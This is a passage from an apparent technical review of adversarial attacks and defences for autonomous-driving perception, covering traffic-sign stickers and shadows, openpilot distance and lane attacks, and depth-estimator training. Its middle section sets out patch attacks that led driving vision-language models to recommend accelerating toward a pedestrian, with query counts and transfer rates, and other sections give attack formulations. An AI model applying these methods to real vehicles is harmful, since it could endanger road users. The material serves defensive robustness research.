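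Distillation is also common in driving research for other purposes. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, aimed to improve ordinary driving. They used perception networks as teachers during training and improved six end-to-end driving models, in one case by 1.4 points on a standard driving score. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, aimed for robustness, but their sign classifiers learned from written descriptions of the signs and never trained on attacked images. No comparable results seem to exist for a steering, lane-detection or segmentation network that learned from a robust teacher under attack.

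Carmakers would also need students of several sizes, since different vehicles carry different computers. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, trained one adjustable network from which engineers can extract any of more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones without retraining, and reported a 60-fold reduction in computation. They too tested only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Some of the method should carry over to driving. An engineer could train a small steering network to output, on an attacked frame, the angle that a large robust network gives on the clean frame. But a classifier's soft labels can show uncertainty by splitting probability between "stop" and "yield", whereas a steering regressor outputs one angle whether the frame is clear or ambiguous. If Lee and Chung's explanation is right, such a teacher could have the same effect as their confident one, because the student would have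 to match an exact angle even on frames it can't process reliably. Their entropy test also wouldn't apply to a single angle. A teacher that output a range of plausible angles might avoid both problems, though that would need separate experiments.

The shortage of robust teachers for driving is a more practical obstacle. Researchers working on CIFAR-10 can download dozens of robust networks and compare them, but a carmaker would first have to train its own large robust driving network on full camera frames.

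## Traffic-sign classifiers facing stickers and shadows

Traffic-sign classification is the driving task most like the benchmarks on which researchers developed adversarial training. The cropped images are small, often 32 by 32 pixels, as in CIFAR-10. But an attacker trying to fool passing cars is more likely to put stickers on the sign or cast a shadow across it than to change every pixel slightly.

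### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known sticker attack is RP2 (robust physical perturbations), which Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker chooses a mask M, which is 1 where the stickers will go and 0 everywhere else, and looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x + M\delta),\, y\big)$$

Pixels under the mask can be any printable colour. To make the stickers work from a moving car, RP2 optimises them on photographs of the sign taken from different distances and angles, with further artificial changes to each photograph.

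Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested two leading defences against sticker attacks on traffic signs. Their network, LISA-CNN, has only four layers and sorts US signs from the LISA dataset into 16 classes. It labelled 98.7% of unattacked signs correctly, including all 40 stop signs that they later attacked. They used Eykholt and colleagues' mask, a group of small rectangles, and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. The researchers pasted the stickers into the image files and never printed any.

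After 1,000 steps of the attack, the ordinary network recognised only 25% of the stop signs. The best PGD-trained network recognised 42.5%. Its training began with ε = 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, then doubled ε to 8 and again to 16. Randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, reached 62.5%. These figures are rough because there were only 40 signs, but both defences still missed more than a third of them.

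Both defences worked against the attacks they were built for. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 8, on signs of all classes, the same PGD-trained network was 86.8% accurate, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary one. Under an L2 attack of size 0.5, the smoothed network was 89.1% accurate, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary one.

### The size of a sticker

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker may change every value by up to 8/255, the largest possible L2 change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. A sticker of 7 by 7 pixels covers only 147 values but can change each by up to 1, so its largest L2 change is √147, or about 12. The largest total changes, measured in L1, are much closer, at 96 and 147, but the sticker concentrates its change on a twentieth of the values.

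A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. Even ε = 16 allows an L2 change of only 3.5, and the networks Wu and colleagues trained at ε = 32 misclassified more than 90% of unattacked stop signs. If every pixel could change as much as a sticker's pixels do, the attacker could replace the whole image, and no network could learn from that.

How much damage a change does depends on where the attacker may put it as well as on its L2 size. Turning three pixels from black to white is an L2 change of 3, so RP2's stickers can easily exceed that. Yet the smoothed network did far better against the stickers (62.5%) than against an L2 attack of size 3 (14.8%). The L2 attacker could change whichever pixels mattered most, while RP2 was confined to its mask.

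### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues' remedy keeps the min-max structure of adversarial training and replaces the attack inside it. They call the method defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). For each training image it works as follows:

1. Slide a grey square of 7 by 7 pixels across the image, two pixels at a time, and record the network's loss at each position.
2. Leave the square where the loss was highest.
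3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the square, for 30 steps in the best version. Each value may move by half the full scale in either direction, which from mid-grey is enough to reach any colour.
4. Train the network on the result, as in any adversarial training.

Step 1 takes up to 256 forward passes for each image. A faster version computes the gradient once, picks the ten positions where the squared gradients inside the square add up to the most, and tries only those. The table gives the best version of each defence:

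| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | Stop signs, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 42.5% | 25% |
| PGD, up to ε = 16 | 97.0% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 70% | 62.5% |
| DOA, full search | 92.5% | 92% | 90.5% |
| DOA, fast search | 95.8% | 85% | 84% |

DOA is a large improvement on the other defences. It trains the network against a single square, but it also protected the network against RP2, which uses several small rectangles. On face recognition, DOA also did much better than PGD training against adversarial patterns printed on glasses frames.

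The choice between the two searches is a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary signs and robustness to stickers. The network with more than 90% accuracy under attack mislabels 7.5% of ordinary signs, nearly six times as many as the original network. The fast version mislabels 4.2%, about three times as many as the original, but its accuracy against stickers is 6.5 percentage points lower. Both still recognised every unattacked stop sign, so the extra errors fall on other signs.

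The figure of 90.5% is also probably somewhat high, because Wu and colleagues used the same 40 stop signs to choose the best of 16 trained versions and to report its score. The versions combined two shapes of rectangle, two kinds of search and four numbers of PGD steps. The others scored between 71% and 88.5%, and even the worst beat randomised smoothing.

Larger stickers weaken the defence. Wu and colleagues also tested a universal patch, a square designed on 15 images to make the classifier output one chosen label wherever the square is placed. A DOA network trained on squares covering about 5% of the image was 90.7% accurate when the patch covered 5%, 81.8% at 15% and 58.7% at 25%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 22.5% at the largest size. A patch that large may also hide much of the sign from a human driver.

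### From image files to printed stickers

Wu and colleagues argue that digital stickers are a harder test because they avoid the practical difficulties of a physical attack. This is reasonable for the attacker's side, but they did not test the effects of blur, glare and dirt from a real camera, which could make the defended network perform worse even without an attack.

In 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues ran a small test of a different defence, their LAMDA method, which distils a vision-language model's knowledge of signs into small classifiers. They stuck two printed RP2 bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers got 6 of the 16 answers right, and versions trained with LAMDA got 12 right.

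LAMDA gained 37.5 points on the printed stickers but only 1.9 to 7.9 points on digital RP2 images, of which there were far more. The printed result probably overstates the benefit, because its 16 classifications all concern one sign with one pair of stickers. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

### Shadows

An attacker can cast a shadow on a sign without touching it, and the shadow looks natural. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated a shadow by drawing a triangle over the sign and multiplying the lightness of every pixel inside it by 0.43, the average they measured in photographs of real shadows. They left the colour almost unchanged.

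The attacker chooses only the positions of the triangle's three corners, which are six numbers. Zhong and colleagues searched for them with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate triangles, drawing each towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found. The search needs the classifier's confidence in the correct label but no gradients, so a defence that only masks gradients would not stop it. It took an average of 91 queries to fool LISA-CNN and 127 to fool GTSRB-CNN, which classifies signs into the 43 classes of the German GTSRB dataset.

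The shadow attack also worked outdoors. Zhong and colleagues shaded a "Speed Limit 25" sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed the sign while moving towards it. The classifier mislabelled all 220 frames, 96% of them as "Speed Limit 35". The researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in each frame, so the test did not include a detector.

DOA is a poor match for this attack. Its squares are small and can take any colour, whereas a shadow can cover half of the sign but only darkens it. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained on shadows. Running the full search on every image in every epoch would have taken too long, so they gave each image a fresh random shadow instead. They call this a modified form of adversarial training, but it leaves out the search for the worst case. They then reran the attack on the retrained networks:

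| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack failed | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, random shadows | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB-CNN, random shadows | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

Training on random shadows lowered clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the attack still succeeded on 59% of the US signs and 74% of the German ones. Even this improvement is surprising, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise gave almost no protection. Random shadows probably helped more because they vary in only six dimensions, so random sampling covers a good part of the possibilities, whereas it covers almost none of them for noise, which varies in thousands.

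Training on worst-case shadows might have protected the networks better, but it would take far longer than PGD training because finding those shadows requires hundreds of forward passes per image. The tests of the defended networks also used only the standard attack, which casts triangular shadows with k = 0.43. On the undefended GTSRB-CNN, nine-sided shadows raised the success rate from 91% to 98%, and darker shadows with k = 0.2 raised it to 97%. An attacker who used either change against the retrained networks would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

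### A much higher price for the same defence

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, report a far worse exchange. They revised the paper in 2026 and renamed it *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*. It includes two ordinary sign classifiers, before and after adversarial training:

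| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shadows |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95% → 74% | 56% → 69% |
| ViT-small | 96% → 68% | 23% → 60% |

YOLOv5-cls gains 13 points on attacked signs and loses 21 on clean ones. If every misread sign does equal harm, the adversarially trained version is therefore better only when attackers have tampered with more than 62% of the signs on the road. This threshold is 43% for ViT-small, about 5% for the fast version of DOA, and about 0.2% for Zhong and colleagues' LISA-CNN. A missed stop sign does more harm than most errors, which would lower all these thresholds, but a defence that misreads a quarter of ordinary signs is unusable in a car.

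The paper doesn't specify the attack used in training or whether the examples were recomputed as the network changed, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. A drop of 21 to 28 points in clean accuracy is not typical of adversarial training on signs, since Wu and colleagues' PGD-trained network lost less than two. It seems more likely that this training was badly matched or badly tuned than that robustness to shadows requires such a large drop.

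### Do vision-language models resist by themselves?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues use these results to argue for vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They fine-tuned six of them on ordinary German signs with the prompt "Identify this traffic sign." This raised the accuracy of NVILA, the best of the six before fine-tuning, from 31% to 99%. The models were not trained on attacked images, but their accuracy under shadows was mostly between 80% and 90%, compared with 56% for YOLOv5-cls.

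The figures need some care, because the paper is not consistent:

- The introduction puts NVILA's accuracy under attack at about 98%. The results table has 86.0% or 91.1%, depending on how the model was fine-tuned.
- The abstract gives an average loss of less than 8% across three driving tasks. On signs, the models fine-tuned for that task alone lost between 8.6 and 15.8 points.
- A table of earlier results gives GTSRB-CNN's accuracy under shadows as 1.77% before adversarial training and 25.57% after. The first figure belongs to LISA-CNN. The correct one is 9.5%, so the table makes the earlier defence look more effective than it was.

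Even with the lower figures, the vision-language models did much better than YOLOv5-cls. A more serious problem is that the paper does not identify the network the shadows were optimised against. In the LAMDA paper, which uses the same attack and comes from the same laboratory, MohajerAnsari and colleagues optimised all the attacks against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, then tested every other network on the finished images. If they did the same here, the test measured resistance to transferred attacks. Shadows fitted to a small convolutional network might well fool another convolutional network more often than a model with billions of weights and a different design.

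Running the attack directly on a vision-language model would not be difficult. The search needs only the probability of the correct answer, which anyone running the model can read. The hardest network Zhong and colleagues attacked took 850 queries on average. NVILA takes about 80 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip, so that many queries would take about a minute. Until someone reports such a test, "natural robustness" to shadows is an untested explanation for a good result on old images.

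The LAMDA paper tested undefended classifiers on shadowed German signs. ViT-B/16, a larger relative of ViT-small, was 68% accurate, and Swin-T, another transformer, was 71% accurate. If the two sets of shadows are comparable, much of the advantage over YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small comes from choosing weak baselines.

There is better evidence that language helps to some extent. LAMDA trains a small classifier to bring its internal features closer to a written description of the correct sign, such as "octagonal red sign", and uses the similarity between class names as soft labels. The text is needed only in training. LAMDA raised ResNet-18's accuracy under shadows from 61.4% to 73.9% and its clean accuracy from 96.0% to nearly 100%. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the descriptions with irrelevant content, accuracy under shadows fell to 55%, so the meaning of the text seems to matter.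 They acknowledge that they tested transferred attacks and leave adaptive ones to future work.

### Attacks fitted to driving vision-language models

Researchers have adapted other attacks to vision-language models, with much more worrying results. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on three models that recommend driving actions: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The researchers placed patches on simulated roadside advertisements and refined them with about 6,000 queries per patch, without access to weights or gradients. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and one on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning into a barrier.

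With a patch in view, the models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The failures lasted six to eight frames in a row, taken half a second apart, so a vote over three to five frames would not have removed them. LeapVAD relies on Qwen-VL-7B to understand the scene, and a version of Qwen-VL was among the models that had kept about 83% accuracy on shadowed signs. LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames with the patch in view, down from 95% without it.

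An attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. In a second paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found that patches fitted to one of the three models kept 73% to 91% of their success rate on the others. Deng and colleagues saw far less transfer between steering networks. *PhysPatch* (2025) had less success against GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. When the target was a speed-limit sign, 35% of its attacks worked.

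These experiments show that combining vision with language gives no general protection once the attacker optimises against such a model. But the patches sat beside the road in a simulator and no experiment put a shadow on a sign, so the results don't show that a fine-tuned sign reader would fail in the same way.

### Stickers against commercial cars

A car on the market has to find a sign, follow it over many frames and decide when to show it to the driver, as well as classify a cropped picture of it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, in real driving and without access to the system, but it covered only one car's system.

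In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from leading brands in the US. They reproduced RP2 and two other attacks that hide a sign from the detector, and fitted each to two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove the cars past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign.

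Twenty-eight of the 30 attacks failed completely. The other two succeeded in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. One was RP2 fitted to Faster R-CNN. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the papers that proposed them.

Wang and colleagues think one cause is memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout the approach only 35% of the time. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one success is enough. If the attack has an independent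 10% chance at each of ten moments, the car registers the false sign 65% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. Memory matters just as much when evaluating defences. A network that recognises a stickered stop sign in half of the frames looks weak by the usual measure, but it could be enough for a car with memory.

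But memory alone can't explain the road tests. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect stop signs had it. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own networks is probably at least as important. Memory would also help little against the shadow in Zhong and colleagues' outdoor video. The classifier misread every frame and labelled nearly all of them "Speed Limit 35", so a car with memory would store the wrong limit.

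The failed attacks are not evidence that the manufacturers use adversarial training or distillation. The cars' networks are secret, and attacks can transfer poorly even to a network that has no defence.

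## Openpilot and YOLOv8 trained on one attack and tested on others

Anyone can download and retrain openpilot's Supercombo network, whereas carmakers keep their networks secret. In 2025 researchers at Louisiana State University retrained Supercombo and the detector YOLOv8 to test whether training on one attack protects against others. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* reports much better distance estimates and mixed results on stop signs. But the researchers probably made their test images by attacking the original networks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the retrained networks would resist attacks designed against them.

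### Distance to the car ahead

The researchers ran Supercombo on comma2k19, a public collection of driving videos, and altered only the part of each frame that showed the car ahead. Their error measure was the average difference, in metres, between the distances estimated from the attacked and clean frames. A positive error means that the car ahead seems farther away in the attacked frame, so openpilot may speed up towards it. Positive and negative errors cancel out, so the average can be near zero even when individual estimates are wrong.

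The experiments used four attacks: random (Gaussian) noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) built CAP-Attack for openpilot in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*.

CAP-Attack relies on malware that can alter camera frames before they reach Supercombo. It makes a faint change to the pixels of the car ahead, moves and resizes that change as the car moves, and refines it with each frame. In simulation without safety features, it caused a collision in all 1,000 runs, while random noise did so in 0.7%. It still caused collisions in 48.7% of runs when the simulation included a driver and an emergency braking system with its own camera. On the road in a real Lexus, it increased the estimated distance to the car ahead by an average of 15.3 metres. Zhou and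 colleagues left adversarial training to future work, and Zhou later helped test it in the Louisiana experiment.

### What carried over between attacks

For each attack, the researchers retrained Supercombo on 9,600 attacked frames, then tested it on frames from the other three attacks. Another version trained on a mixture, with 2,400 frames from each attack. These are the average errors in metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres:

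| Training | Noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
| Noise | – | 4.21 | 7.43 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | −0.06 | – | 16.83 | 12.51 |
| Auto-PGD | −0.09 | 2.92 | – | 6.50 |
| CAP-Attack | 0.18 | 3.31 | 7.78 | – |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 4.17 | 5.84 | 4.89 |

Every retrained version had much smaller errors under the three stronger attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, errors of more than 10 metres triggered sudden acceleration and then a collision. The mixture's average error of 5.84 metres under Auto-PGD is below that level, but errors on individual frames could still have been higher. The Louisiana researchers used recorded video, so the retrained network never controlled a car.

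Training on plain noise cut the error under Auto-PGD to 7.43 metres, less than half the error after training on FGSM. This was surprising because noise had helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier so little.

The use of stored test images could explain the difference, because retraining on almost anything may stop old attacks from working, even if new attacks would work just as easily on the retrained network. The experiment did not include a version retrained only on clean frames, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect.

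The paper's description of its method supports this explanation. The paper defines adversarial training with the usual min-max formula, but the procedure it describes is static adversarial augmentation. The researchers made a set of examples for each attack, retrained on one set and tested on the others. For the mixture, they trained on a random quarter of each set and tested on another quarter. The description doesn't suggest that they attacked the retrained networks, so this was not an adaptive test. Stored frames are an especially poor stand-in for CAP-Attack, which would keep adapting its perturbations to whatever network the car was running.

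The test scenes may not have been new either. The paper does not report whether the attacks used different source frames. If they shared frames, a network trained on the noisy version of a frame and tested on the FGSM version had already been trained on the same car at the same distance.

### An error of 43 metres at long range

When the car ahead was 60 to 80 metres away, the network trained on the mixture had an average error of −43.04 metres under Gaussian noise, compared with 0.14 metres for the original network. With that error, a car 70 metres ahead would seem to be about 27 metres away, which could make openpilot brake hard for no reason.

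The researchers suggest that adversarial training improved the network at close range but made it worse at longer distances. Their other results don't fit that explanation well. At 60 to 80 metres, the same network's errors under the other three attacks were between 0.16 and 1.47 metres, and under noise at 40 to 60 metres its error was −0.02 metres. The network may fail only under noise at long range, or the table may contain a mistake. The experiment needs repeating before anyone treats this figure as a known side effect of mixed training.

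The paper reports no scores on clean frames for either network after adversarial training, so its results don't show whether the defence makes the networks perform worse in ordinary driving.

### Stop signs

For the second task, the researchers set YOLOv8 to look only for stop signs. They used 416 attacked images for each attack, with RP2's stickers in place of CAP-Attack. The table gives mAP50:

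| Training | Noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.5% | 72.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Noise | – | 89.3% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| FGSM | 94.5% | – | 95.1% | 87.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 98.9% | 85.6% | – | 85.6% |
| RP2 | 55.1% | 40.8% | 88.1% | – |
| Mixture | 90.6% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.0% |

Training on RP2 lowered the detector's mAP50 under FGSM from 72.7% to 40.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from false alarms. The retrained detector found 60.4% of the stop signs, almost the same as the original's 61.0%, but a third of its boxes were wrong, compared with a tenth before. The researchers conclude that it had overfitted to the sticker pattern. The result also fits Tramèr and Boneh's finding that robustness to one kind of attack can conflict with robustness to another.

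Auto-PGD hardly affected the original detector. Single-step FGSM and random noise each did far more damage, and both results are standard signs that the Auto-PGD attack was weak. The researchers suggest that Auto-PGD has little effect when there is only one class to detect, but FGSM and noise were tested on the same single class. A poor fit between the attack and the task seems more likely. Zhou and colleagues found that Auto-PGD's usual goal, a wrong class label, did not suit Supercombo, and they had to replace it. A detector with one class has no wrong label to switch to, so an attack has to suppress the detection. Unequal perturbation budgets are another possible cause, but the paper doesn't report them.

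Small differences in the table are not reliable. Under the usual definition, the mAP50 of a detector with one class can't be lower than its precision multiplied by its recall. Under Auto-PGD, the mixture-trained detector had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.6%, so its mAP50 should have been at least 96.7%, but the reported score is 87.9%. Reported scores are below the minimum for their test in 14 of the 21 tests of retrained detectors, but in none of the four tests of the original. The researchers may have calculated the two groups of scores differently.

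Whether mixed training helped depends on the score used. It raised mAP50 under noise and FGSM but lowered it under Auto-PGD and RP2. Recall rose under all four, including from 83.8% to 89.0% for stickered stop signs. The collapse under FGSM after training on RP2 does not depend on the choice of score, because the mAP50 in that case is consistent with the precision and recall.

### Patches on other objects

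The Louisiana researchers did not test any detector on the single attack it had trained on. *AdROD* fills part of this gap, because it includes a YOLO detector trained on stop signs with adversarial patches as a baseline for its own defence. These are the attack success rates, each covering several kinds of patch:

| Object carrying or near the patch | Original detector | Trained on stop-sign patches |
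|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85% | 9–19% |
| Traffic light | 44–73% | 23–48% |
| Car | 87–91% | 50–61% |
| Person | 59–69% | 65–68% |

Training on patched stop signs made attacks on stop signs much less effective. RP2's success rate, for example, fell from 70% to 15%. Some protection carried over to cars and traffic lights, but none to people. Clean mAP50 over all classes fell from 56.2% to 53.9%. The attacks were again generated using the undefended detector, so the results probably overstate the protection.

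### Blurring or repairing the image instead

Engineers can also leave the network alone and clean up each image before it arrives. The Louisiana researchers tried several ways of doing this:

| Defence | Distance error within 20 m, Auto-PGD | Distance error at 60–80 m, Auto-PGD | Stop signs found, RP2 | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 83.8% | – |
| Median blur | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 83.6% | about 20 ms |
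| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 81.3% | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 90.0% | 1–2 s |
| Retraining on the mixture | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 89.0% | none |

Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It helped YOLOv8 against noise and FGSM but did little to reduce errors in close-range distances. According to the paper's discussion, it cut the errors under FGSM and Auto-PGD by more than 10 metres, but the results show reductions of 0.7 metres under FGSM and 8.9 metres under Auto-PGD.

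Randomisation worked well at close range, but it made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too close under every attack, including plain noise. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a distance-dependent side effect than the single figure of −43 metres.

Diffusion repair, which uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a clean picture, was about as effective as mixed training but far too slow. Openpilot processes 20 frames a second, so a repair that takes one to two seconds would put it 20 to 40 frames behind. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 28 to 56 metres in that time.

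Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test of input defences by having openpilot drive in simulation under CAP-Attack. They tried median blur, added noise, JPEG compression and fewer colour levels. Some settings of JPEG compression and colour reduction lowered the attack's success rate, but they also caused dangerous situations when there was no attack. CAP-Attack succeeded every time at every setting that left ordinary driving safe.

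Emergency braking and driver intervention may offer more protection than these filters. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fed openpilot false distances and road curvatures in a closed-loop simulator. They found that these interventions may prevent more accidents than some machine-learning defences, especially if the brakes have their own sensor. Steering errors were harder to correct than distance errors, although very alert drivers prevented more of the resulting accidents.

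### The Dirty Road Patch

The best-known steering attack on openpilot is the Dirty Road Patch, which Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. The patch is large and looks like an ordinary road repair with dirt on it. Its grey pattern makes openpilot's lane-centring system detect the lane as bending to one side. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. Across 80 scenarios built from real driving recordings, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, and the car left its lane in less than a second on average.

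The researchers fed the attack's false lane positions into openpilot in a real Toyota, rather than putting a full-sized patch on a public road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and its automatic emergency braking never activated.

Sato and colleagues tried five defences that alter the image before it reaches the network: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, median blur, and an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Strong settings stopped some attacks but also made the car leave its lane on roads without a patch. At settings that did not affect normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. They did not try distillation or adversarial training, but named adversarial training as future work.

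Adversarial training would take an unusual amount of computation for Openpilot. Openpilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, so a wrong lane estimate in one frame moves the car by less than a millimetre. The patch therefore has to mislead the network over many frames, and each frame depends on how far the car has already drifted. To find the worst case, the training program would have to simulate an approach to the patch and improve the patch's pattern over the whole sequence, then repeat this as the network changed. Training on single altered frames would take much less computation, but it might not protect against errors that build up over many frames.

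Researchers later looked for a defence outside the lane-detection network. In the workshop paper *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues found that openpilot's confidence in its lane lines drops as the car nears the patch, before the car starts to drift. The standard software responds by relying less on the lane lines and more on a separately predicted path, which the patch has also bent.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the drop in confidence to detect attacks. When it detects one, a second network estimates how uncertain each lane line is, and the planner gives more weight to the more certain side. The system can also reuse the most confident result from the previous seven frames, and it adapts the car's speed. This reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55% to 90% compared with standard openpilot.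 Because the defence depends on the drop in confidence, an adaptive test would have to include patches designed to bend the predicted lane while keeping openpilot's confidence high.

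## Depth estimators trained against simulated patches

The openpilot experiments probably tested retrained networks on adversarial images computed against the original networks. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) computed new attacks against each retrained network and still found a large gain in robustness. Their networks estimate depth from a single camera image. When an attacker could alter a tenth of the pixels on a car, retraining reduced the average shift in the car's estimated distance from 6.08 metres to 0.25 metres. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) added further tests in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*.

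### Strong colours and missing distances

A patch on a car has to work in changing light and from different distances, so attackers use strong colours instead of faint changes. L2 and L∞ budgets describe such patches badly, as with the stickers on traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues used the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. With a budget of a tenth, up to one in ten of the object's pixels may take any colour.

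Adversarial training also needs a correct answer for each attacked image. For depth, that means a measured distance, usually from an expensive laser scanner. Many depth networks train without such measurements, including Monodepth2, the main network in these experiments. Without measured distances, a network trained against attacks could learn to give the same wrong distance with and without the attack.

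Monodepth2 learns from pairs of images taken from slightly different positions. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. In KITTI, the public driving dataset used here, the two cameras are 0.54 metres apart. With an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, the shift in pixels is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{700 \times 0.54}{\text{distance in metres}}$$

A car 10 metres away shifts by 38 pixels between the two images. If the network estimates that it is 16 metres away, the formula gives a shift of only 24 pixels. A program that uses this smaller shift to rebuild one image from the other will copy pixels from the wrong place and distort the car. The training loss is the difference between the rebuilt image and the real one, so training doesn't require measured distances.

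### Rebuilding one view from the other

Cheng and colleagues added attacks to this procedure. Each training step works as follows:

1. Paste a photograph of a car's rear into both images of a pair, as if it were a flat board of the car's real size. The distance is random between 5 and 10 metres, and the viewing angle is up to 30 degrees to either side.
2. In one of the images, alter up to a tenth of the board's pixels to make the current network place the car as far away as possible.
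3. Run the network on the altered image to get a distance for every pixel.
4. Use those distances to rebuild the unaltered version of that image from the other image.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the unaltered one.

The search in step 2 looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{1}{D(I'_\delta)},\, 0\right)\right] + P(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le \epsilon$$

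D gives the estimated distances for the altered image I′, and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term shrinks as the estimated distances grow. The average is over random backgrounds, distances and angles, so that the change works in more than one scene.

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, because changing an altered pixel a little more does not affect the number of altered pixels. The penalty P is a smooth substitute that levels off for large changes, so it pushes each pixel towards either no change or a large one.

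The perturbations are recomputed as the network changes, so this is adversarial training and not static augmentation. It differs slightly from the usual min-max problem, since the attack maximises distance while training minimises the reconstruction error. The attack also does not include perturbations that make a car look too close, which could cause needless braking.

The network can't reduce the loss by being consistently wrong, because the rebuilt image has to match a real one. Retraining an existing network took about 10 hours on one graphics card.

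### Errors before and after

Cheng and colleagues tested each network on 100 background scenes, with the car 5 to 30 metres away. They compared two training attacks, the L0 attack and PGD noise of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared two losses. One was the reconstruction loss, and the other trained the network to copy the original network's distances for the clean image. These are the average errors in metres for Monodepth2:

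| Attack in the test | Original | Reconstruction, L0 | Reconstruction, PGD | Copying, L0 | Copying, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, a tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| L0, a third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 | 2.08 | 4.09 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
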